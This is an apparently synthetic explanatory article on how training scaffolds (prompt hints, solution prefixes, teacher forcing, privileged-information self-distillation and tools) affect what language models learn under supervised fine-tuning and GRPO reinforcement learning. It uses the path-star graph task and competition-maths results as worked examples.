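# When training scaffolds raise a model's score but weaken what it learns

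## What is a training scaffold, and why do developers use one?

A training scaffold is any help that a language model gets during training but may not have when deployed. It can be a hint in the prompt, the first half of a solution, a second model with access to the answer, or a calculator. The word comes from education research, where scaffolding means temporary support that lets learners do something beyond their current ability and is removed as they improve. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for text that developers add to a model's prompt during training and remove at evaluation. It is useful to include tools and the text that a model learns to continue as well, because with any of these forms of help, a model may get better at using the help without getting better at the task.

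### One equation, four kinds of help

Zhang and colleagues use the equation x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0 as an illustration. Substituting t for x² gives the quadratic t² − 3t + 1 = 0, so t is (3 ± √5)/2, and taking square roots gives four values of x, about ±1.618 and ±0.618. Most of the difficulty is in noticing the substitution.

The most common scaffold, though rarely called one, is the correct text so far. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and in its basic training it learns to predict the next token of text that somebody else wrote. Suppose that text is a worked solution of the equation. When the model has to predict what follows "so t =", its input contains every earlier line as the author wrote it, including the substitution, even if the model's own attempt would have gone wrong in the first line. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Supervised fine-tuning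 (SFT) applies it to written solutions, after the model's general training. When the model is used, it has to build on its own lines, including any mistakes. In at least one puzzle, a graph search called the path-star task, the correct text reveals so much that the model never learns to search.

A developer can also put help into the prompt. For the equation, Zhang and colleagues suggest a hint to substitute t = x², which leaves the model to solve the quadratic and recover x. A stronger hint would supply the factors, (x² − x − 1)(x² + x − 1), leaving the model little to do. Another kind of help is a prefix, the opening part of a correct solution, which the model has to complete.

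The help can also come from a teacher that has seen the answer. In on-policy self-distillation, as *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) defines it, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also receives extra information, such as the worked solution. The student writes its own attempt at the equation. At each token of that attempt, the teacher assigns probabilities to the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The solution is called privileged information because it is available only during training.

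Tools are the last type of scaffold. A model that can run a line of Python can find the four roots without doing any algebra. The software that passes the code to an interpreter and returns the result is part of the harness, which includes an agent's tools, prompts, memory, control loop and stopping rules. The concern with tools is harness overfitting, where the agent's skill depends on one particular harness.

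### Why reinforcement learning gets stuck

SFT needs someone to write the solutions, and it trains the model on text it would not have produced itself. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three small models on solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and all three got worse at competition maths. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average fell from 65.8% to 41.5%. In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), however, SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B from 28.4% to 37.3%. That model started out weaker, and the solutions came from a larger model of the same family.

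Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts instead. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and training is on-policy when it uses rollouts from the current model. If the answers can be checked, nobody has to write a solution, because the developer can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from general training to reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in between, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

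Most work on hints uses a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the model samples a group of G rollouts, 64 in the original paper and often 8 since. With checkable answers, each rollout gets a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then computes an "advantage" for every rollout:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

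Training makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. If one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If four succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

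*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes one such group, from a model with a code interpreter. Four of the eight rollouts used up their 8,192 tokens without calling the interpreter, and a fifth ran out after a single failed call. The other three kept running code until they reached the eight-turn limit, and settled on programs with the same basic flaw. A human tutor could teach a lot from these failures, but they give GRPO no training signal.

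How often does this happen? If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, a group contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With groups of 8, the probability that a group contains both successes and failures is about 0.99 at a success rate of 50%. It stays at 0.83 or higher between 20% and 80%, the range where *DRIFT* (2026) considers GRPO reliable. At a success rate of 2% it is about 0.15, so roughly six groups in seven provide no learning signal. At 0.1% it is below 0.01.

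Many training problems are too hard for the model to solve in any of its rollouts. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-MATH-17K, a common training set, and it produced at least one correct rollout in 32 attempts on fewer than half of the problems. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), plain GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems within 16 attempts. The share of unsolved problems depends heavily on the match between model and data. On the problems that Liao and colleagues used, Llama-3.2-3B never produced a correct rollout for 40.2% of them in a whole GRPO run, against 1.3% for the much stronger Qwen3-4B. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every rollout fails and the model's performance. Some of that correlation must arise because better models fail fewer problems, so it is weak evidence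 that groups wasted on these problems cause poor results.

One remedy is to sample more attempts per problem. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 64 attempts contains both successes and failures about 73% of the time, but takes eight times the computation. At 0.1%, the figure is only 6%. Developers can also drop the hopeless problems, but Liao and colleagues point out that this tilts training towards the easy ones. Qu and colleagues tried rewarding the model for more varied output, but the randomness of its text rose sharply and hard problems remained unsolvable. They also mixed in easier problems, hoping that skills would carry over. Progress on the hard problems was faster at first, then levelled off below what training on them alone achieved.

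So developers use hints to make mixed groups more likely. A hint that raises the success rate from 2% to 50% increases the chance of a mixed group from 0.15 to 0.99. If the hint is so strong that the success rate reaches 98%, the chance falls back to 0.15. Liao and colleagues had the model write hints for itself from the reference solutions, and used them only when every rollout in a group failed. The share of problems for which Llama-3.2-3B never produced a correct rollout fell from 40.2% to 30.0%.

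Developers also use scaffolds to help a model learn to solve problems that it otherwise couldn't. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, trained models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with plain GRPO. Most of the problems that the models newly solved were ones that the untrained model could already solve at least once in 16 tries. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it can sometimes solve. Hints are a way to increase the number of such problems, and a teacher that has seen the answer could help in a similar way. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a teacher with the reference solution got from a failed partial attempt to the right answer in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the 1.7-billion-parameter student.

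### Whether the help stays in the input at the update

Suppose a hint has produced a mixed group for the equation. All eight rollouts began from the equation plus the hint. An update raises or lowers the probability of each token *given some input*, and the developer must decide whether to keep the hint in that input.

If the hint stays in the input during the update, training changes how the model responds to the equation with the hint. Liao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues keep the hint, as does *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The same weights handle the equation alone, so the model can improve there too, but the calculation doesn't determine by how much. The model may have learned what to do when given t = x², which is little use without the hint. Xia and colleagues measure this dependence as hint reliance, which compares, on a log scale,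 how likely a successful rollout is with and without the hint. The same is true of teacher forcing, where the correct earlier text is in the input at every update, and of ordinary training with tools, where the tool output stays in the context.

If the developer deletes the hint before the update, training instead pushes the model to write the hinted rollout when it sees only the equation. Wang and colleagues do this, as do Nath and colleagues, and *Beacon* (2026) does it for a model that reasons about images with tools. The rollouts are then off-policy, as *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) explains, because the model wrote them with the hint but is updated without it. The usual correction is an importance weight, which is the probability of each token under the current model without the hint, divided by its probability under the earlier model with the hint. If a rollout opens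 with "as the hint suggests", the phrase gets a tiny weight and has little effect, because the model would almost never write it without the hint. Unfortunately, a useful step such as "let t = x²" also has little effect if the model almost never writes it without the hint.

Self-distillation removes the help by design, because the student never sees the solution. This can push the student to act on information it lacks. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), some students that saw only the question at test time referred to "the given solution" in their answers. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* proves that when the teacher's predictions depend on the hidden solution, the best a student can do under a standard training objective is to match the average of those predictions over all the solutions the teacher might have had.

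Liao and colleagues compared the two choices directly by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on very hard problems, sampling with hints in both cases. When tested without hints on six maths benchmarks, the model averaged 59.2% if training had kept the hint at the update and 56.5% if it had dropped it. But Nath and colleagues, who drop the hint and apply the importance weight, beat plain GRPO by up to 4% on average across maths benchmarks. Dropping the hint evidently need not ruin the training, but the two studies' models, hints and problems differ too much to rank the approaches.

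### What the score measures

A model's aided score is its score with the help present, and its unaided score is its score with the help removed. Transfer here means improvement on problems or settings other than those in training. Xia and colleagues also use "transfer" for the step from hinted to unhinted success on the same question, which the unaided score covers here.

People who watch a training run mostly see the aided score. Wang and colleagues describe an "illusion of high rewards" in training with partial solutions, where the reward climbs quickly while accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test set, stays flat. Because the test has different problems as well as no hints, flat accuracy could mean that the model depends on the hints, or that it learned the training problems and nothing more general. Distinguishing between these explanations also requires an unaided score on the training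 problems. Qu and colleagues report both kinds of score. Their model solved 10% more of its hard training problems without guidance, and its first-try accuracy on new competition problems rose from 48% before training to 58%.

Even if a model improves when tested without the scaffold, the scaffold may not have caused the improvement. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* found that teachers without the worked solution often did as well as teachers with it, so some of the gain came from something other than the solution.

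A model can have help during training, at test time, both, or neither. Zhang and colleagues report results for all four combinations on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere.

| Help in training | Help at test | Example on ALFWorld | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | GiGPO, a relative of GRPO, on the bare tasks | 86.7% |
| Yes | No | AutoScaffold, with strategies in the prompt during training only | 93.9% |
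| No | Yes | The untrained model with ReAct, a prompting method | 12.8% |
| Yes | Yes | SkillRL, which keeps written skills in the prompt | 89.9% |

The untrained model scored 4.1% without ReAct, so help at test time can triple a score while the weights stay the same. The SkillRL figure comes from a larger model (7 billion parameters, against 1.5 billion in the other rows), and it doesn't show how much of the success would remain if the skills were removed.

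The evidence on whether scaffolds harm learning is mixed, and some of it comes from this benchmark. AutoScaffold has a stronger model rewrite the strategies every ten training steps and shows them for at most half of the groups. When Zhang and colleagues instead gave the same student a fixed set of skills from an earlier project, its unaided success rate was 78.6%, eight points below the 86.7% it reached with no scaffold. Those skills were not written for this student, which may account for part of the drop. Showing the adaptive strategies in every group gave 86.0%, which is too close to plain training to count as harm but eliminates AutoScaffold's gain. The losses can be larger in self-distillation. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, cites a case where privileged information made reasoning models up to 17% worse in relative terms, because the students learned to skip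 a stage of reasoning they needed at test time.

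## Why can a model trained on correct text fail to learn the task?

For a prompt p with the correct answer r₁, r₂, …, r_L, teacher forcing trains the model to raise the sum

log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, r₁) + … + log P(r_L | p, r₁, …, r_{L−1})

For every term after the first, the model's input includes the correct earlier tokens. The developer has all these tokens in advance, so the computer can process every position at once instead of waiting for the model to write. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a main benefit, along with more stable updates.

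A model trained on correct text can fail in two ways. It may predict each next token well when the earlier text is correct, but fail once it has to continue from its own mistakes. Or it may never learn to predict certain tokens, because the correct text made the rest of the answer too easy to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that critics of language models often confuse these problems. A program that checks the output and backtracks might correct a model's occasional mistakes, but it can't recover a plan that the model never learned.

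### Errors that compound in use

If a model gets each token wrong with probability 1%, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. Many of these errors are harmless, but exposure bias is a more serious worry. A model trained only to continue correct text has had no practice recovering from errors, so one mistake may make the next more likely.

The classic analysis comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) restates a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell: if the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε per step, its performance over H steps can fall short of the expert's by an amount of order εH². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The learner makes its first error at step t with probability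 ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and if it is completely lost from then on, it loses all H − t + 1 remaining steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, it loses about 4.9 steps on average in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of lost steps. A learner that recovered immediately after every error would lose only 0.1 steps on average in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

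How inevitable is the square? In the worst case, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves, no algorithm avoids it, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. But *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) derives a more reassuring bound for learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that language models use. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the squared distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole attempts is at most

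2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate policies and δ the permitted chance that the bound fails. The length H doesn't appear. It can come back in through |Π|, for example if the learner needs a separate rule for every step, but a language model uses the same weights at every position. So compounding is a real possibility in long outputs, but not a mathematical certainty.

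An early remedy was scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues proposed in 2015. During training, it sometimes replaces the correct input token with one sampled from the model, and does so more often as training goes on. The target is still the next token of the original text.

Ferenc Huszár objected in 2015 that scheduled sampling trains the model towards the wrong distribution. The method puts some of the model's own words in the input but still takes the targets from the original text, which may have begun differently. Suppose the training data are "red rose" and "blue sky", equally often, and the model's own first word replaces the correct one with probability q. When "red" is the correct first word, the target is always "rose". When the model sampled "red" itself, the original text was "blue sky" half of the time, so the target is "sky" half of the time. The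 best prediction after "red" is therefore "rose" with probability 1 − q/2. At q = ½, a model that has minimised its loss perfectly will write "red sky" or "blue rose" a quarter of the time. At q = 1, it ignores the first word when choosing the second.

### A shortcut that the correct text creates

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task to isolate the second failure. A path-star graph has a start node with several arms, each a simple chain of nodes. The model sees the list of connections in random order, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from start to goal. Here is an example with five arms of four nodes each:

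- 7 → 31 → 4 → 58 → 12
- 7 → 19 → 66 → 23 → 40
- 7 → 85 → 2 → 71 → 9
- 7 → 50 → 37 → 14 → 93
- 7 → 28 → 61 → 45 → 6

The model would see the 20 connections shuffled together, not grouped by arm. If the goal is 40, the answer is 19, 66, 23, 40. The easy way to find it is to work backwards, since only 23 leads to 40, only 66 leads to 23, and only 19 leads to 66. But the model has to write 19 first, so it must do all of this internally beforehand. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) makes the same point, that what looks like a simple next-token prediction requires looking ahead along the whole arm.

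With teacher forcing, the other three nodes need no planning. When the model has to predict 66, its input already contains 19, and only one connection in the list starts from 19, so the model can look up the answer. It can get 23 from 66 and 40 from 23 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The look-up fails only for the first node, because five connections start from 7.

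A model that has learned the look-up but guesses the first node gets (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 80% of the tokens right under teacher forcing. When it writes the path itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so it gets only 20% of whole paths right.

Further training doesn't fix the first node. Once the look-up works, three of the four terms in the training sum are close to their maximum and provide almost no training signal, though they could have taught the model to trace an arm. The remaining term rewards the model only if the entire backward search is right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that if there are C candidate operations for each of l steps, the model has to find one combination among C^l, with no credit for getting part of it right. Ten candidates give 1,000 combinations over three steps and 10¹⁸ over 18 steps. They acknowledge that every step in path-star happens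 to be the same operation, so a model inclined to repeat one operation would have only C possibilities to try.

The experiments used 200,000 generated training graphs, with node labels drawn from 100 numbers, and tested the models on new graphs of the same shape. The models were a small transformer and a small Mamba model (a recurrent architecture), both trained from scratch, and the pretrained GPT-2 Large. The table gives GPT-2 Large's accuracy on the new graphs.

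| Graph | Standard training | First node only | Without the correct prefix | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 4 nodes | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 19 nodes | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 4 nodes | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 4 nodes | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 4 nodes | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Models trained the standard way never did better than picking an arm at random. To check that they had learned the look-up, Bachmann and Nagarajan started them on a random arm. On graphs with up to ten arms, all three models followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Compounding errors explained almost none of the failure, since the small transformer stayed accurate even on paths of length 40 when given the correct first node.

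In the third condition, a meaningless token replaced every correct node in the input, so the model had nothing to look up. GPT-2 Large then solved three of the five graph shapes, and on the five-arm graphs it learned the later nodes first, as expected if it was working backwards. But removing the scaffold also made training much harder. The small transformer solved only the easiest graph, and Mamba solved none. Reversing the path worked best. When the model writes 40, 23, 66, 19, it can find each node from the one before with a single look-up, so teacher forcing does no harm.

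In the "first node only" column, the model had to predict just the first node, and it still did no better than guessing. So this step is very hard to learn from its own label alone, even without the shortcut. When the shortcut is available, it uses up the additional supervision that could have helped.

### What makes the task learnable

This doesn't explain why the first node is so hard. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, repeated the experiment and found that the result depends heavily on how the graph is presented. With shuffled connections, an ordinary left-to-right model failed in all 11 runs at every size from two to five arms. When the connections of each arm stayed together in order, and the question came before the graph, it succeeded in every run. That version is much easier because the model can count back a fixed number of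 positions from the goal. But Frydenlund also trained a model that reads the input in both directions to solve the shuffled version in most or all runs, using teacher forcing with some of the answer masked. He also proved that a left-to-right transformer can represent a solution, so the difficulty is in finding it.

In a second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) found several small changes that let left-to-right models learn the shuffled task. One was to hide some of the correct earlier nodes or replace them with random ones. He describes the replacement as a simplified form of scheduled sampling, so a remedy for the first failure can also help with the second. It helps for a different reason, which is that the model can no longer rely on the look-up. Bachmann and Nagarajan had written that such methods do not address the training failure.

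Frydenlund also let the question name any node on the arm during training, instead of always the last one. If the question names the first node, the model only has to copy it, and if it names the second, one backward look-up is enough. The model can learn these short searches and extend them. The shortcut is still available, since the correct earlier nodes remain in the input, but on small graphs the model learns to find the arm anyway. Training on arms of varying lengths also worked. Frydenlund concludes that success depends on whether training breaks the search into smaller problems, and that preventing the shortcut is just one way to do this.

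His methods all stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous. Some also depended on details unrelated to planning. Naming any node on the arm succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs with the original data format, a fixed set of training graphs and the question at the end.

Larger models get further without such help, but not by much. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models to give only the first node, with arms of a single fixed length and no written reasoning. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned the task for arms of three nodes but failed at four, where Bachmann and Nagarajan's models also failed. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, not train, beat chance at up to seven.

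Fine-tuned models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes performed at chance. But the best models trained on shorter arms could handle arms of up to eight nodes at test time. The models were evidently capable of the longer search but could not learn it from first-node labels on arms that long. Xu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long searches learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. This agrees with Frydenlund's explanation that easy cases in the training data help the model learn the hard ones.

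### Making the model look further ahead

Several remedies keep teacher forcing but add a target that the model cannot get from the look-up. In multi-token prediction, the model has extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead from the same input. In the example, one output predicts 19 from the prompt and the start node, and a second has to predict 66 without having seen 19. Developers can discard the extra outputs after training and generate text in the usual way, as in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) and *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

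Huang and colleagues found that, on graphs with two arms, a single extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million training examples, while next-token training stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. They explain this for a simplified two-layer transformer and a path with one node between start and goal. The extra output has to predict the goal, which teaches the first layer to attend to the goal node in the prompt. The second layer can then learn to find the node that leads to it. With next-token training, both layers have to learn their halves of the search at the same time, and neither half is useful without the other.

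Multi-token training has benefits beyond blocking the shortcut. Huang and colleagues also trained models on trees that branch at every node, where the previous node no longer determines the next. Models trained to predict only the next token began to learn this task, but multi-token training was still better in most settings. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

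Thankaraj and colleagues left the model and its loss almost unchanged and rearranged the data. Their method, Trelawney, copies a piece of the later path, between special markers, to a point before the first node after the start. The model might see "7, [66, 23], 19, 66, 23, 40", where it has to predict 66 before it sees 19. They trained on a mixture of original and rearranged paths, and the copied piece never included the first node after the start or the goal. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 arms of four nodes, accuracy rose from 50%, 20% and 5% to 100%, even when the model wrote the path without a copied piece. With two arms of nine nodes, accuracy without a copied piece stayed at about 50%. It reached 91% only when the model first wrote a piece of the later path itself, and only if the copied pieces had varied in position and length during training. For longer paths, the training helped mainly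 by teaching the model to write down an intermediate goal.

Success on path-star also depends on the amount of data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) note in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that two related methods had succeeded using an unlimited supply of new graphs and only 50 node labels. When they used the original 200,000 graphs and 100 labels, multi-token prediction did not solve all of their graphs, which had up to seven arms. Their own method, which also trains the model to predict its next internal state, scored close to 100% on every one.

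These methods help much less with ordinary language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and tested them on standard multiple-choice benchmarks. Next-token training averaged 58.8%, multi-token prediction 58.7% and their own method at most 59.2%. If the path-star failure were widespread in ordinary text and these benchmarks were sensitive to it, we would expect a larger gain.

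### Evidence that next-token models do plan

Researchers also have direct evidence that language models look ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's interpretability researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented candidate words for the end of that line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line that led to a different rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after next-token prediction, so the planning may not come from next-token prediction alone. But a survey by Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, describes an earlier study, *Future Lens*, that found something similar in GPT-J-6B, a model trained on plain text. Simple probes could predict two or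 three tokens ahead from one of the model's internal states.

A probe of this kind shows only that the model carries information about what it will write. As Bachmann and Nagarajan remark, that may be information about a bad plan. The rhyme experiment is stronger evidence of planning, because changing the planned word changed the words leading up to it. This result is hard to reconcile with the broad claim that next-token prediction cannot produce planning, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that teacher forcing fails on some tasks and that planning without written steps tends to be shallow. Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead takes only modest planning, and poems contain plenty of easier cases to learn from.

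A developer should expect the shortcut when most of an answer follows mechanically from its earlier parts, but an early choice depends on several steps of work that the answer doesn't show. The risk is greater if a partly correct search earns no credit and the training data contain no shorter versions of the problem. Path-star has all of these features by design, and its node labels carry no meaning that could help the model.

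Real tasks usually have only some of the features that cause this failure. In a worked solution of x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0, the algebra after the substitution t = x² follows largely from the earlier lines, and the substitution is a small share of the tokens. However, the even powers hint at the substitution, and a textbook has easier examples of the same trick. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a milder case, addition written from left to right, where the first digit of a sum can depend on carries from all the later ones. On three-digit sums, a small transformer trained without the correct prefix needed fewer examples than one trained in the standard way, and one that wrote the digits in reverse needed fewer still. They also conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to resolve plots without learning to set them up. They did not test this, and Frydenlund doubts that the problem extends to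 tasks so much richer than path-star.

### Whether on-policy training removes either failure

On-policy training addresses exposure bias directly, because the model trains on its own text, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning also avoids Huszár's objection, because it rewards the model's own attempt rather than training it to predict the next word of a different text. Training on its own mistakes still doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to recover from them, since the worst-case result in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* applies even to learners that can consult the expert during training.

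The path-star failure is harder to fix. Bachmann and Nagarajan doubt that reinforcement learning can teach the correct plan to a model that can't plan at all, because the model may give the right solution almost no probability. Low probability isn't the obstacle with five arms, since a model that guesses the arm succeeds 20% of the time. Most groups of eight rollouts would then contain both successes and failures, which GRPO needs in order to learn.

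The reward adds little. Suppose the model answers immediately and always follows the arm it has picked. Its chance of success on a graph is P, the probability it gives to the correct first node. The simplest form of reinforcement learning follows the gradient of P, which equals P times the gradient of log P. This gradient points in the same direction as supervised training on the first node alone, and GPT-2 Large never did better than guessing with that training. Larger models would probably learn short arms this way, as they did for Xu and colleagues, but get stuck on longer ones.

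Reinforcement learning is more likely to work if the model can write out steps before it answers. Xu and colleagues avoided reinforcement learning in their experiments because it usually lets the model do this, and they wanted to measure planning without written steps. When they used supervised training to teach models to write out the search from the goal back to the start, the models solved graphs 20 steps deep after only 20 updates. A model trained on-policy would have to find that search itself. If even a few of its rollouts trace the path backwards, rewarding correct answers will make those rollouts more common. If none do, the developer has to supply some of the steps, for example as a hint or a partial solution.

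## When does training with hints or partial solutions carry over to the bare problem?

If a developer supplies the opening of a solution, reinforcement learning can reward the model for finishing it. But the model is then trained only on what comes after the hint, and on hard problems the opening is often the part it can't do. In the extreme case of path-star, a prefix that contained the first node would leave only look-ups, so nearly every rollout would succeed, leaving GRPO almost no learning signal.

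Experiments on competition maths have gone much better. Models trained with prefixes or hints usually also improve on the bare problem (the same problem without help). It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the hints, because reinforcement learning without them often produces most of the same improvement.

### Finishing a correct solution

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a method called PrefixRL. They chose 1,000 maths problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts. For each one, they kept sampling from the model until it produced a correct solution. They cut that solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and added each opening to a separate copy of the problem. This gave 3,000 prefixed problems, which they mixed with the 1,000 bare ones.

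During training, the model writes the rest of the solution itself and earns a reward if the final answer is correct. The update trains it only on the tokens it wrote, not on the prefix. Setlur and colleagues excluded the prefix because the model would almost never write that text itself, and training on such text caused problems. When they fine-tuned the model on the full solutions first, the randomness of its output collapsed, and after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning it solved fewer problems when given 64 tries at each. Adding the full solutions as extra rollouts with importance weights made training unstable.

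Adding prefixed problems changes what the training rewards, so it could favour a model that is worse at the bare problems. Setlur and colleagues prove that the best model under the new objective is also a best model under the old one, provided that every solution is correct and that some setting of the model's weights would make it write all of these solutions with certainty. A model with those weights would solve all 4,000 problems and get the highest possible total reward, 4,000. Any other model that reaches this total must also solve the 1,000 bare problems.

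The proof requires the training mix to include bare problems. Without them, a model could earn the maximum of 3,000 and still fail every bare problem. The theorem also describes only the result of perfect training, which no real run achieves.

Setlur and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of PrefixRL needs only polynomially many attempts to learn a task that rewards just one exact sequence of tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to find the whole sequence by chance, which takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with its length. With prefixes of every length, a model can learn the last token first, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. Their actual runs used three prefixes per problem, none shorter than 40% of the solution, so the proof doesn't explain how the model gets from those prefixes to solving the bare problem.

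They therefore tested that step separately by training only on prefixed problems, with prefix lengths in a limited range, and measuring accuracy at every length, including zero. Accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then at shorter ones, and eventually on the bare problems. When all the prefixes were very long, improvement took more training, but accuracy on the bare problems had measurably improved after 800 steps. The bare problems were the training problems without their prefixes, so the result doesn't show transfer to new problems.

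In the main experiments, Setlur and colleagues compared PrefixRL with fine-tuning on the same solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same accuracy on the bare training problems with half the computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. Its final accuracy was more than 45 points higher with Llama and 30 points higher with Qwen3-4B. On AIME 2025, a 30-problem American competition, Llama's first-try accuracy went from 38.2% to 61.3%. Prefixes written by Qwen worked about as well for Llama as its own.

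### How much the hints add

Qu and colleagues use human-written solutions in their method, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration). For each hard problem, they look for the shortest prefix of the solution that lets the untrained model succeed at least once. They then train on equal numbers of guided and unguided copies of the problems. The guided copies include the prefix and an instruction to study the partial solution and complete it.

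The rise in first-try accuracy from 48% to 58% was on AIME 2025, in a run that also included easy problems. A run on the same mix of problems without guidance reached 57.2%. The table shows first-try accuracy without help for each mixture. HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is a harder competition.

| Training problems | Guidance | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
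| None (untrained model) | – | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard only | No | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard only | Yes | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | No | 8.2% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | Yes | 14.3% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | No | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | Yes | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Most of the gain on AIME came from the easy problems. Guidance added 3.5 points when the model trained on hard problems alone, but only 0.1 points once the training set included 1,000 easy ones. It helped mainly on the hard problems themselves. As the number of easy problems grew, accuracy on the hard ones fell from 13.6% to 2.2% without guidance but stayed near 14% with it. Qu and colleagues attribute the fall to ray interference, in which reinforcement learning keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards, at the expense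 of the rest. With guidance, the model can earn rewards on the hard problems too.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, made a similar comparison with Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They trained it for 2,000 steps with the first part of a written solution in each prompt, then repeated the training on the same problems without these hints. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 53.1% before training, 60.4% after training without hints and 63.3% after training with them. The hints therefore account for about 3 points of the roughly 10-point gain. They also sped up training, with accuracy already at 61.1% after 1,100 steps.

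### Why practising the ending helps with the beginning

Qu and colleagues explain the carry-over as stitching. For example, the prefix for the equation x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0 might contain the substitution t = x². From guided rollouts, the model learns to get reliably from the quadratic to the four roots. Without the prefix, it then needs to find the substitution only occasionally. When it does, it will probably finish correctly, and the reward will reinforce the substitution along with the later steps. Before the guided training, the model might have found the substitution but still reached a wrong answer and received no reward.

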